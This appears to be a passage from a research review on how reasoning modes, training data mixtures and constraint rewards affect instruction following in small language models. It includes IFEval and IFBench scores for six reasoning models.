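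Switching off a model's reasoning mode may not stop all of its reasoning. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that Qwen3 8B, with reasoning switched off, still wrote phrases typical of reasoning in its answers to maths and science questions, whereas Qwen2.5 7B Instruct wrote none. Comparisons between the two modes may therefore understate how much reasoning helps or harms instruction following.

### Whether training rewarded instruction following

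The switch changes small models' IFEval scores by a few points, but reasoning models of about the same size differ by far more than that. Ettinger and colleagues tested these six in one setup:

| Reasoning model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 88.2 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.4 | 37.1 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 86.0 | 34.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 59.6 | 16.7 |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 51.7 | 23.0 |
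| OpenReasoning Nemotron 7B | 42.5 | 23.4 |

All six models reason at length, so reasoning alone can't explain their 46-point spread on IFEval. Mathematical ability can't explain it either, because OpenThinker3 and OpenReasoning Nemotron match Olmo 3 Think on MATH.

Whether a model was trained to follow constraints explains the results better than whether it was trained to reason. Olmo 3 Think was trained on reasoning examples whose final answers obeyed constraints, and its reinforcement learning then rewarded such answers directly. In the Think mixture ablation, adding constraint examples to purely technical reasoning data nearly doubled the IFEval score, although the models trained with and without those examples both learned to reason at length.

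The choice of technical examples also affected the score. Replacing the code problems in the technical mixture with another set lowered it from 35.7 to 26.6, while adding SYNTHETIC-2, a collection of verified reasoning problems, raised it to 53.4. Reasoning data can therefore improve constraint following even when that is not its main purpose.

The effect of rewards is harder to isolate. Constraint following fell when Fu and colleagues rewarded correct solutions and rose when Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded meeting constraints, but the two experiments used different prompts and tests. A decisive experiment would train one small base model in four ways, with and without written reasoning and with and without rewards for meeting constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues came closest to this, but only their models trained from a base model reasoned before answering.
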